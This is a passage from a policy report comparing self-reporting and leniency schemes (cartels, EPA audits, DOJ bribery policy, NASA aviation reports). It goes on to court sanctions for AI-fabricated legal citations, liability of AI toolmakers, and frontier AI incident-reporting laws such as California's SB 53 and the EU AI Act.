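Insurers have some power to change this because they pay for much of the work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers of AI systems encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, and add the results to a shared incident database. A company that wants several million dollars from its insurer has a strong reason to write the report. But if a court can order the company to give that report to the people suing it, its lawyers will tell the investigators to keep it vague. The requirement would work much better with a rule like Germany's, which would let the insurer and the regulator read the report but prevent its use as evidence against the company. Victims would still need another way to learn what happened to them.

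## Do leniency and no-blame reporting schemes bring more violations to light?

Germany's rule protects only the notice itself, so a company that reports a breach can still face a large fine. Some US authorities promise much more to people who report their own violations, up to complete freedom from punishment. These schemes cover price-fixing, pollution, bribery by companies and pilots straying off course. All of them have produced reports, but the number of serious violations reported varies widely.

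### Cartels and the race to confess

A cartel is a group of competing firms that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Its victims seldom notice, because an inflated price looks like any other price. In 1978, the US Justice Department's antitrust division created the first leniency programme, a published rule that promises a reduced penalty or none to those who report themselves. It had little effect until 1993, when the division made the offer nearly automatic. Since then, the first firm to report a cartel before an investigation begins has escaped prosecution, along with its executives if they cooperate. A firm can sometimes qualify after an investigation has begun. The cartel's other members still face prosecution.

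Suppose two firms in a cartel would each pay $100 million if caught, the authority has a 10% chance of catching them, and each would earn another $30 million by carrying on. The first firm to confess pays nothing. If a firm is sure that its partner will stay silent, staying silent is worth $20 million to it on average, and confessing is worth nothing. But if its partner confesses, a silent firm pays the full $100 million, while a firm that also confesses has an even chance of being first and expects to pay $50 million. On these figures, a firm does better to confess if it thinks there is more than about a 29% chance that its partner will. If the authority's own chance of catching the cartel rises from 10% to 25%, the threshold drops to about 9%.

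A lawyer who finds an invented case in her own brief has no accomplice who might report it first, so the part of the cartel scheme that relies on that threat would not work on her.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, studied the 1993 reform using every cartel case the Justice Department filed over 20 years. Miller found that cartel discoveries jumped immediately after the reform and then quickly fell back to their earlier level, according to *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a background paper for the OECD. The jump remained after he allowed for the business cycle, the antitrust division's budget and its fines. He took the jump as a sign of better detection, and the fall as a sign that fewer cartels were forming.

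The second conclusion is weaker because it depends on undetected cartels. Suppose 20 cartels form each year, and each year the authority finds 10% of all existing cartels while another 10% break up on their own.

| | New cartels a year | Share found each year | Cartels in existence | Cartels found a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 20 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Just after it | 20 | 20% | 100 | 20 |
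| Later, if leniency deters | 15 | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| Later, if detection slips back | 20 | 10% | 100 | 10 |

The last two rows both end up with 10 discoveries a year, but one economy has twice as many cartels as the other. Lapenta gives a similar warning about Miller's result, which depends on the assumption that the cartels the authorities discovered resemble those they missed.

Leniency itself might cause detection to fall back. Harrington and Chang (2015), in *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?*, model an authority with limited staff that accepts every leniency application. If customers and employees expose 20% of cartels and the authority wins 75% of the resulting cases, a cartel whose members all keep quiet has a 15% chance of being fined. If leniency cases take up so much time that the authority wins only 40% of its other cases, that chance falls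 to 8%. The most stable cartels, whose members trust one another, then have less to fear than before, while the leniency applications come from cartels that were collapsing anyway.

Harrington and Chang show that a leniency programme can leave an economy with more cartels even while it attracts many applications. According to Lapenta, this is most likely when leniency cases take about as much work as other cases and penalties are low. The result depends on the assumption that an authority can't freely choose its cases, since one that could would never do worse with leniency than without it. This assumption looks realistic, because Lapenta cites a review of the European Commission's cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017 in which all but two investigations began with a firm seeking immunity.

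The European evidence on detection is also less encouraging than Miller's. Among 61 cartels that the Commission fined between 1990 and 2003, investigations became about a year and a half shorter after the Commission introduced leniency in 1996, but the number of cartels it detected did not rise. Confessions seem to have made cases easier to prove without uncovering many more.

The number of leniency applications is also hard to interpret, because a fall could mean that cartels have become rarer, that firms fear detection less, or that confessing has become more expensive. Applications fell by 58% in OECD countries between 2015 and 2021. They then recovered, and the OECD (2025) counted 383 worldwide in 2023, the most since 2016. According to the OECD's later figures, they fell by another 20% in 2024. Harrington has pointed out that large numbers of applications and convictions are both encouraging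 and discouraging, since a programme that deterred cartels should eventually have few left to uncover.

Confessing may have become more expensive partly because immunity covers only the authority's penalties. Customers can still sue, and a confessing firm is an easy target. Legislators have responded by reducing what that firm owes, and in the United States it pays customers their actual losses instead of triple damages. Lapenta describes an experiment by Bodnar and colleagues in which participants played the roles of three competing firms. When customers could sue, participants applied for leniency less often, although the drop was not statistically significant, and the cartels became more stable.

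Confessing first can still spare a firm a very large fine. A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* reports that the first firm to confess to a cartel in car starter batteries avoided a fine of about $1.13 billion in 2025.

### Companies that inspect themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy offers less than full immunity. The discounts described earlier waive the whole punitive part of a fine only after a systematic audit. The EPA also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution. It won't routinely ask to see audit reports, which removes some of the risk that Pfaff and Sanchirico saw in writing them.

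The company must have found the violation voluntarily, not because a permit required the test or an inspector was about to arrive. It must normally report the violation within 21 days and then fix the problem. It must still pay back any money it saved by breaking the rules, so that it can't profit by polluting and then reporting it.

The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Is EPA's Get Out of Jail Free Program Working?* reports that a few thousand companies have turned themselves in. But a comparison of early cases under EPA's Audit Policy with ordinary enforcement cases found that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, often a failure to file a required report. Audits can find missing paperwork easily, and companies can correct it cheaply. Missing reports can matter because inspectors rely on them, but many of the disclosed violations were less serious than a hidden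 toxic leak.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if the authorities had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. The theory of the reported penalty predicts this. Suppose a factory saved $20,000 by breaking a rule and, if caught, would have to pay that back plus $100,000 as punishment. Reporting the violation after an audit costs it $20,000. The expected cost of silence is $120,000 multiplied by the chance of being caught, so reporting is cheaper once that chance exceeds about 17%. A manager who put the risk at 10% before an inspector's visit and 25% after it would switch from silence to reporting.

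However, another study found no sign that inspections or enforcement led companies to use the policy more. It did find that large companies used the policy more than small ones. Large companies have staff whose job is to look for violations, so the difference may reflect their ability to find problems more than their willingness to admit them.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted inspections away from these companies, and the results suggest that this was justified.

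An earlier version of the study was more cautious. In it, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of fewer accidental toxic releases at facilities with clean records, but not at those with a history of violations. A regulator that reduces scrutiny of every company that confesses would therefore be making a mistake with past violators, the companies that most need watching. Reducing scrutiny too far would also weaken the reporting scheme, because recent inspections are part of what gets companies to report.

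### When prosecutors promise to drop the case

US prosecutors can charge a company with crimes its employees commit on its behalf, such as bribing a foreign official. For decades, companies that confessed could only hope for leniency. *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026) traces how that changed. In 2016, a pilot programme set terms for leniency in foreign bribery cases, and the Justice Department made it permanent in 2017. The department's Criminal Division extended it to all its corporate cases in 2023. On 10 March 2026, the department issued a single policy for every corporate criminal case except antitrust, which keeps its own leniency programme.

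Under the 2026 policy, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that reports its misconduct voluntarily, cooperates fully and promptly fixes what went wrong, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The National Law Review's examples of these are particularly egregious misconduct and a repeat offence within five years. The company must still hand over its profits from the crime.

Since 2016, a company's report has counted as voluntary only if the company made it before there was an imminent threat that the misconduct would come out, and within a reasonably prompt time after learning of it. A department official said in 2023 that reports made within six months had mostly counted as prompt. The chemicals company Albemarle waited about nine months after it had evidence of misconduct, and prosecutors decided that was too late.

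Companies that narrowly miss the conditions get a smaller benefit. Unless the circumstances are especially bad, they get an agreement not to prosecute lasting less than three years, 50% to 75% off the fine and no requirement for an outside monitor, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*. Crowell's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) reports that this discount is smaller than before. Companies that never report but cooperate once prosecutors find them can also get a fine reduction, and the 2023 policy raised the maximum from 25% to 50%.

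That last discount gives companies a reason to wait. Suppose a bribe earned a company $10 million, and the fine before discounts would be $20 million. If the company reports and qualifies in full, it loses the $10 million profit. If it says nothing, is caught and then cooperates, it loses the profit and pays half the fine, $20 million in total. Reporting is cheaper on average only if the chance of being caught is above 50%. Without the discount for late cooperation, the company would lose $30 million if caught, and reporting would be cheaper if that chance were above about 33%.

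If the company is unsure how prosecutors will treat its report, its chance of being caught must be higher still before reporting is worthwhile. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they will treat the report as a near miss, reporting costs it between $12.5 million and $15 million on average, so it needs to believe that its chance of being caught is at least 63%.

Andrews and colleagues, who are defence lawyers, list the same considerations but do not quantify them. They add the cost of cooperating with an investigation that may widen, and the publicity when the department publishes its decision. They conclude that the choice is still difficult, even under the more generous terms.

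In foreign bribery, where the policy has run longest, the Justice Department announced only about 20 of these decisions between 2016 and 2025, or roughly two a year. There is no way to tell from that total whether few companies found bribes or few admitted the ones they found.

Critics think US authorities already let large companies off too lightly, as the law professor John Coffee argued in *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (2020). The self-disclosure policy gives that criticism some force, because a company that only hands back its profit ends up where it would have been without the bribe. In the example, a company with a 60% risk of being caught would have lost $12 million on average by staying silent, so the $10 million bribe would not have been worth paying, but under the policy the company can report and break even.

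The argument for forgiving companies that report bribery is that their reports give prosecutors evidence against the employees who paid the bribes, whom the policy does not protect. This is a benefit only if prosecutors charge those employees. In a cartel, prosecutors can also punish the remaining firms after the first confesses. A company that paid a bribe alone has no such accomplices, so forgiving it weakens deterrence more.

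The policy may therefore be too generous to companies that were likely to be caught, because they gain the most from full forgiveness. It may also be too harsh on the companies that could most easily keep the secret, because they would still pay $10 million to reveal it.

### Reports that go to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier. The crew told their company, but pilots at other airlines never heard about it.

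The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US pilots, set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could suspend them. In 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which has expertise in aviation and no power to punish anyone. Since then, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

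For example, a pilot who flies into restricted airspace by mistake describes what happened on a form. NASA staff read the report and may call for details. They then remove everything that identifies the pilot and send back the part of the form with the pilot's name, stamped with the date. If the report reveals a hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can correct it.

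FAA regulations bar the agency from using these reports to punish people, except for reports about accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it also waives the penalty as long as the pilot meets several conditions. The violation must have been unintentional, and it must not have involved a crime or an accident or shown that the pilot lacked the competence to fly. The pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years and must have filed the report within ten days, with the stamped slip as proof. The FAA can still record the violation, but it won't impose a fine or a suspension.

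NASA passes reports of accidents or crimes, with names, to the investigators or prosecutors responsible. Someone who deliberately broke a rule can still file a report but can't expect a waiver.

The incentives differ sharply from those in the other three schemes because a pilot who writes to NASA is no more likely to be found out, whereas a company that writes to prosecutors is certain to be. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the FAA will notice the mistake and impose a suspension that costs the pilot $10,000. Filing removes an average loss of $500 and takes perhaps half an hour. If the FAA never notices, the pilot has lost only that half hour. The earlier condition that f be below the cost of silence is therefore met almost automatically.

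Pilots and others have filed about two million reports since 1976, and roughly 100,000 a year recently. But the number of reports does not measure how safe flying is, just as a count of court rulings does not measure how careful lawyers are. Reports can rise while errors fall, if easier online forms or an airline's encouragement lead pilots to report a larger share of their mistakes. Two pilots may also report the same event, and some reports describe a hazard that broke no rule. NASA warns that its database can't show how common a problem is.

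Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a similar system for AI in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. They describe such schemes as passive because the authority waits for information to arrive. They warn that overly broad or vague reporting duties can discourage people from taking part or overwhelm the authority with poor-quality reports.

The drawback of the aviation scheme is that nobody can act on a report against the person who wrote it. If a pilot makes the same dangerous error every month and reports it each time, NASA will learn a good deal about the error, but the FAA will not find out who is making it unless it notices on its own.

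### What makes reporting work

Comparing the four schemes can show which features occur with which kinds of report, but the schemes differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any single feature.

| | Cartel leniency | Audit Policy | Justice Department policy | Aviation reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection by others | Weak, since victims rarely notice | Inspections | Whistleblowers, the press, other agencies | Controllers and radar |
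| Race to be first | Yes | No | Little, except against whistleblowers | No |
| Promise | Nearly automatic | Published discounts | Published, with room for judgment | Regulation, with a dated receipt |
| Who receives the report | Prosecutor | Regulator | Prosecutor | NASA |
| Does the reporter know it is a violation? | Almost always | Often only after an audit | Not always | Usually |

The risk that others will detect a violation matters most when the report goes to whoever can punish it. This risk seems to have pushed factories to disclose, and it is the main thing a company with a bribe to hide has to estimate. A race to confess first can partly replace it. In laboratory experiments, immunity for the first to confess deterred cartels even when the authority could not have found them by itself, as long as the fine was high, apparently because participants were afraid of one another. Harrington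 and Chang's result gives reason not to rely on this outside the laboratory, where some cartels have members who trust each other.

An authority can also create a race to report within a single firm by paying its employees to come forward. JD Supra describes a US programme that offers whistleblowers in antitrust cases up to 30% of fines above $1 million. It made its first award, of $1 million, in January 2026, in a case of bid-rigging on an online platform for used-car auctions. Such rewards give a firm a reason to confess before its staff report it, but also a reason to tell fewer of them what happened.

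The best evidence that a credible promise matters comes from the cartel programme, where the same authority made a vague offer and later a firm one. A department official said in 2005 that applications had jumped to about two a month after the 1993 revision. But the revision also protected executives, and the official was praising his own programme, so certainty may not explain the whole increase. Still, the 2026 corporate policy leaves prosecutors to decide what counts as "prompt", "full" and "egregious", and a company has to guess at each before it can estimate the benefit of confessing. A pilot has much less to guess at because the slip shows the date.

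Sending reports to a separate recipient appears to increase their number the most, but it suits only some violations. It works for honest mistakes when the authority needs to know the cause more than who made them. Court filings fit that description only partly. A bar association could collect anonymous accounts of how invented cases got into briefs and warn other lawyers, but the judge still needs to know which brief is wrong. The lawyer would also have to correct the record, which would identify her.

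Finally, people can only report a violation they know about. Cartel members meet in secret because they know the law, and a pilot usually learns about an altitude error from a controller within minutes. But a factory manager may need an audit to discover a missing permit. Bribery can be obvious, but a consultant's inflated invoice might be a bribe or just a bad contract, and a company that investigates for months to find out may then have waited too long for its report to count as prompt. Lawyers who trust a chatbot are more like the factory manager, because they may not know that their filings contain errors. An offer of leniency would do little for them until they found out, for example through a citation check on old filings.

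## Should the penalty fall on the person, the supervisor, the firm or the tool's maker?

A law firm can check its old filings much more cheaply than a court can, and it can train, supervise and dismiss the people who wrote them. Partly for that reason, US law generally makes a firm liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, even when they broke its rules. Lawyers call this strict vicarious liability, because the firm answers for someone else's act and its own care is no defence.

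Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that this rule can make a firm less willing to police its staff. Policing lowers the firm's penalties by deterring some wrongs, but raises them by making the remaining wrongs more likely to come out. If the second effect is larger, the firm saves money by not policing.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives an example of a firm that expects to pay more in fines if it monitors its employees. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the government catches one in five, so the firm expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the government catches half, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. A larger fine would not persuade the firm to monitor, because it raises the expected fines in both cases by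 the same proportion.

### A firm decides whether to audit

Suppose a law firm's staff file 20 briefs a year that cite an invented case, and each brief does $3,000 of harm to the court and the other side. Courts find 30% of them and make the firm pay $10,000 each time, so on average the firm pays for the harm it does.

An audit of filed briefs would cost $15,000 a year. Staff who knew about it would check more carefully and file only 12 briefs with errors. But an audit also makes the remaining errors easier to find, as in Pfaff and Sanchirico's work on pollution, so 60% of the 12 would be discovered even if the firm didn't report them.

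| | False briefs | Penalties | Audit | Total for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 20 | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Audit, full penalty for each error that comes out | 12 | $72,000 | $15,000 | $87,000 |
| Audit and report, $3,000 for each error | 12 | $36,000 | $15,000 | $51,000 |
| Audit and report, no penalty | 12 | $0 | $15,000 | $15,000 |

The audit is worth having because it prevents $24,000 of harm for $15,000. Under the ordinary rule, though, it costs the firm an extra $27,000, and doubling the penalty would raise that to $39,000.

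Arlen and Kraakman propose what they call composite liability. The law sets a high penalty and reduces it for a firm that monitors its staff, investigates and reports what it finds. The reduced penalty equals the harm divided by the chance that the wrong comes to light. That chance is 100% for a firm that reports everything, so it pays $3,000 per error. Auditing then saves the firm $9,000, the same amount it saves everyone combined. The firm would also rather report an error it has found and pay $3,000 than hide it and run a 60% risk of paying $10,000.

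Cutting the penalty to zero would also persuade the firm to audit, but would give it less reason to prevent errors or think about how much AI-drafted work it takes on. Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion* notes that Arlen opposes a complete defence for firms with compliance programmes.

The scheme needs courts that can tell a good audit from a poor one. Arlen and Kraakman accept that courts will make mistakes, but argue that even a badly defined duty produces some monitoring, while strict liability may produce none.

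Arlen's problem also applies only to measures that make the firm more likely to be caught. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish these from preventive measures, such as screening new staff or locking up the painkillers in a warehouse. A citation check before filing is preventive, because deleting an invented case from a draft prevents the violation. Strict liability gives a law firm good reason to run that check, but it discourages the firm from rechecking briefs it has already filed, where the undiscovered errors are.

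### Why a personal penalty bites, and where it goes wrong

A large firm can absorb a $10,000 fine without any one lawyer noticing. A fine on the lawyer is harder to ignore, because malpractice policies commonly exclude fines and sanctions. But Arlen and Kraakman point out that firms tend to bear their employees' liability for unintentional wrongs anyway, either by reimbursing them or by paying higher wages. A firm cannot serve a lawyer's suspension for her, so penalties that affect her licence probably have more effect than fines.

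The same fear can stop an associate from telling her boss. Suppose she finds an invented case in a brief she has already filed, and her firm dismisses anyone responsible for such a mistake, which would cost her $40,000. If she tells her supervisor, she loses the full amount, but if she says nothing, she has a 30% chance of losing it, or an average loss of $12,000. The court may offer the firm a generous discount for reporting, but the firm can't report a mistake it doesn't know about. To get her to speak up, it would need its own leniency programme, with a penalty for owning up that costs her less than $12,000, perhaps just a warning.

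In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (Circuit Court of Cook County, 2025), a jury awarded $24 million over brain damage that lead paint had caused in two children. The housing authority's lawyers asked the judge to set the verdict aside and cited a case that did not exist. A partner had got it from ChatGPT. She did not check it or tell her colleagues she had used ChatGPT, and she expected several other partners to review her draft. The lead partner signed the brief without reading the cases. He said he had no reason to suspect AI because the firm prohibited it, though by then the firm had replaced its ban on unapproved use with a rule that lawyers must check what AI produced. A ban can make review harder, because a lawyer who breaks it is unlikely to tell the reviewer which passages need checking.

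The firm dismissed the person who had used ChatGPT and told the judge that the problem came from one lawyer. At a hearing 58 days after the other side had exposed the fake case, the lead partner insisted three times that it was the only one. The children's lawyer then found fourteen places where the brief misrepresented real cases, and the firm did not blame AI for any of them. Dismissing her had given the firm an explanation that covered only a small part of what was wrong with the brief.

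The judge made the firm pay $49,500 and the lead partner $10,000, and said the most serious misconduct came after the lawyers had time to find and disclose all the errors. The partner who had used ChatGPT paid nothing in this case. The Illinois rule applies only to the lawyer who signs, and the judge thought the press coverage and the loss of her job had been enough to deter her.

Penalising the supervisor has a similar weakness. Buell's *Criminally Bad Management* (2017) explains that managers are prime targets because of their leverage over employees, even when they commit no crime themselves. Sullivan, by contrast, was convicted over the Uber breach because he had run the cover-up, and prosecutors spared the company. The Illinois conduct rules make a partner responsible for a colleague's misconduct if he knows of it in time to limit the damage and does nothing, so a partner might conclude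 that it is safer not to know. The *Jordan* judge removed that protection by treating the failure to read the other cases as a breach in itself.

### Who paid when a team got it wrong

Judges have dealt with very similar failures by sending the bill to different people.

| Case | Lawyer who used AI | Lawyers who passed it on or signed | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey v. State Farm*, 2025 | Nothing | Nothing | Two firms, $31,100 between them |
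| *Jordan*, 2025 | Nothing, but lost her job | Lead partner, $10,000 | $49,500 |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, 2026 | $2,500 and $3,500, both barred for two years | $1,000 each and removal from the case | Nothing |

In *Lacey*, a California case, a special master almost put fake authorities into an order. According to his sanctions order for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), a lawyer at one firm used AI to write an outline and sent it to a second firm without saying so. Nobody at either firm checked it. The special master thought the second firm's response to his questions was perhaps the worst part. When he wrote that he could not find two of the authorities, the firm thanked him for catching them and deleted those two, but left about half a dozen other errors in place.

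Even so, he penalised no individual. He called the episode a "collective debacle" and accepted the lawyers' full admissions. Most of the $31,100 covered his own time, and he made the firms jointly liable, so the other side could collect the whole sum from either. Joint liability suits an error that arose in the handover between two firms. Sparing the individuals also rewarded their candour, although lawyers elsewhere may have noticed that they paid nothing.

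He also struck out the briefs and refused the client the documents she had asked for, though he accepted that she was clearly not at fault. He reasoned that lawyers will take more care if citing fake law loses them the motion. That may be true, but the client could not have prevented the error.

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi considered each lawyer separately, and the firms paid nothing. Neither of the two local lawyers had read the filings, and one habitually let his out-of-state colleague sign for him. Both reported themselves to the Mississippi Bar after the hearing. The judge gave them credit for this but still fined them and removed them from the case. Both clients had to find new lawyers within 60 days.

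The case of one of the drafters shows how little the threat of a personal penalty can achieve. She apologised to the judge in person in January 2026, but in March, with her penalty still undecided, she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited nonexistent cases and statutes. She works alone, with no firm to supervise her, and had no AI policy. For someone like her, the two-year bar is useful mainly because it keeps her out of the court.

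A local lawyer in Delaware avoided a fine in November 2026. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility anyway. If the judge spared him because he accepted blame, the leniency was sensible. If the judge spared him because the filing arrived late, local lawyers have a reason not to ask for drafts early.

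### Does a policy protect the firm?

Under Delaware's version of Rule 11, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a lawyer had blamed a paralegal's review for false citations, and his corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. Will ordered the firm to describe its AI policies, training and safeguards, which is close to the inquiry that Arlen and Kraakman's scheme would require. In November she fined the lawyer $2,500 and did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. The firm's answers may have persuaded her not to penalise it, but she could have had other reasons.

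A policy helped a firm most clearly in *Johnson v. Dunn*, where the firm had required lawyers to check AI research. Judge Manasco released the firm and punished the individuals. In *Jordan*, a policy did not help because the firm had failed to find out what its lawyers had done even after it knew there was a problem. Judges may be rewarding what firms do rather than what their policies say, which would explain both results, but two cases are weak evidence for a rule.

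A firm's AI policy can make things worse for the employee. One *Withers* drafter was a partner in a firm that required lawyers to verify AI research, and the judge treated her breach of that rule as evidence of bad faith. She paid $3,500, while the drafter who worked alone and had no policy paid $2,500. The partner had also played down the error, so the policy does not explain the whole difference. A policy that protects the firm but exposes the employee gives her another reason not to tell the firm about a mistake.

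Judge Mark Kearney in Pennsylvania used a firm's AI policy in a way that avoids this drawback. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that he ordered one lawyer to pay $4,000 to a legal aid organisation and the other to share his firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group, as a lesson to others.

### When the violator cannot pay

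Arlen and Kraakman's main reason for holding firms liable is that employees often can't pay a large enough penalty. Suppose an employee puts customer records into a public AI tool and does $300,000 of harm, and a regulator has a 30% chance of finding out. The penalty would have to be $1 million for the expected penalty to equal the harm. If she can pay only $50,000, her expected penalty is $15,000, a twentieth of the harm. Her employer could pay the rest, and it could also block the tool, which a regulator can't do.

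With lawyers the sums are smaller, but collecting them can still be hard. Law360 reports that the New York lawyer who had to pay nearly $39,000 gave the lawyers who uncovered his AI use the "runaround" when they tried to collect it directly. Joint liability helps if there is a firm with money, but not if the lawyer works alone or the person has no lawyer.

### Making the other side look

Judges have also begun to hold opponents partly responsible for missing false citations. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes two California appeals. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the judges fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and called the appeal frivolous, but refused to award the other side its legal fees because its lawyers had not alerted the court to the fakes. In the other, a man seeking shared custody of a dog complained that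 the trial judge had relied on fake cases, but he had lost the right to object because his own lawyer had copied them from the other side's letter into a proposed order.

This makes discovery more likely without raising the penalty on the person who made the error. But the clients lose their fees or their arguments. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, also warned of a "slippery slope" towards sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate.

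The *Jordan* judge instead rewarded the law firm that had exposed the errors. That firm received the $59,500 for the 59.5 hours its lawyer had spent, at $1,000 an hour. The lawyer was working for a share of the award, so he would otherwise have been paid nothing for the checking. A reward works only if the violator can pay it, and in *Jordan* a large firm was paying.

### The maker of the tool

In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had helped a former Nippon employee try to undo a legal settlement. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, explains that the employee, Graciela Dela Torre, had settled a disability claim against Nippon in January 2024 and later became unhappy with the terms. She filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, and later a new lawsuit, according to the complaint as ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued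 for practicing law without a license* describes it. Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, as *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports.

OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). Jetstream Security's *AI Advisory* described the motion as undecided, and nobody seems to have reported a ruling since.

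Making the toolmaker pay can make users less careful if its payment reduces theirs. Suppose a lawyer expects to lose $300 by filing an unchecked brief. A $150 check that removes 90% of the risk cuts her expected loss by $270, so she checks. If she could recover half of any penalty from the maker, the check would save her only $135, less than it costs, and she would skip it. A separate penalty on the maker that left hers unchanged would avoid this problem. A court can do this with fines, because their total doesn't have to match anyone's loss. Compensation is harder to add this way because Nippon can't recover the same $300,000 twice.

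A better tool can make its user less careful even when nobody shifts the blame. If the maker cut the tool's error rate by two-thirds, the lawyer's expected loss would fall from $300 to $100, which is less than the $150 that checking costs, so she would stop checking. Suppose 6% of her drafts used to contain a false citation and checking cut that to 0.6%. With the better tool, 2% of her drafts contain one and she files them all unchecked, so the court receives more than three times as many filings with a false citation from her as before. To keep her checking, the court would have to raise the fine as the tool improved or make checking cheaper.

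Some errors are also beyond the maker's control. One of the *Withers* drafters used research software designed for the states where her firm normally practised, which did not include Mississippi. The judge found that she knew this and used it there anyway.

The case for holding the maker liable is strongest when nobody else can pay or be deterred. A woman living on a disability settlement is unlikely to have $300,000, and fines aimed at lawyers do little to deter her. Arlen and Kraakman's reasoning for holding firms liable is the same, and it has the same problem. If the maker is liable for every bad motion, the next plaintiff can use a study of how often its tool drafts them as evidence, so the maker has a reason not to do the study. Requiring makers to test for invented cases, publish the results and link each citation to its source, and letting those that comply pay less, would avoid this.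 It would also give makers less reason to stop answering legal questions altogether, a step that would hurt people who can't afford a lawyer.

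## What penalties do frontier AI developers face, and are they large enough to matter?

Lawmakers have begun to penalise the makers of the most powerful models directly, mostly for failing to publish or report required information and less often for harm their models cause. Three US states and the European Union have passed such laws, and several bills are pending in Congress.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, set the pattern for the other states. It places the most duties on large frontier developers, those that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written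 for legislators, a report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's own use of the model.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are close copies with shorter deadlines. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts all three laws as enacted, but *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the AI testing organisation METR, notes that New York's takes effect only on 1 January 2027. In Europe, the AI Act sets the duties and fines, and a voluntary code of practice sets out the deadlines.

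| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Exempt from public records law | $1 million per violation |
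| RAISE Act, New York | Same definition | 72 hours | State agency | Broadly as in California | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| SB 315, Illinois | Same definition | 72 hours | State agency | Limits on sharing assessments of internal use | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European AI Office | Sharing abroad only under confidentiality agreements | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
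| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Four kinds of incident, one of which requires actual harm | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Commerce Department, or police in the 24-hour cases | Officials who need to know, and state attorneys general who opt in | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million per day for breaching an emergency order |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed | Dangerous behaviour and capabilities, thefts of models, near misses | 7 days | Commerce Department | Exempt from public records laws | $2 million per violation per day |

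Signatories to the European code must report incidents in much more detail than California requires. They must explain the root cause and the chain of events, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A developer that hasn't signed, such as Meta, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

California requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty only for large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue doesn't count as large, so it would break the law by concealing an incident but wouldn't face this fine. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the fine, so a large developer's risk also depends on which cases that office chooses to pursue.

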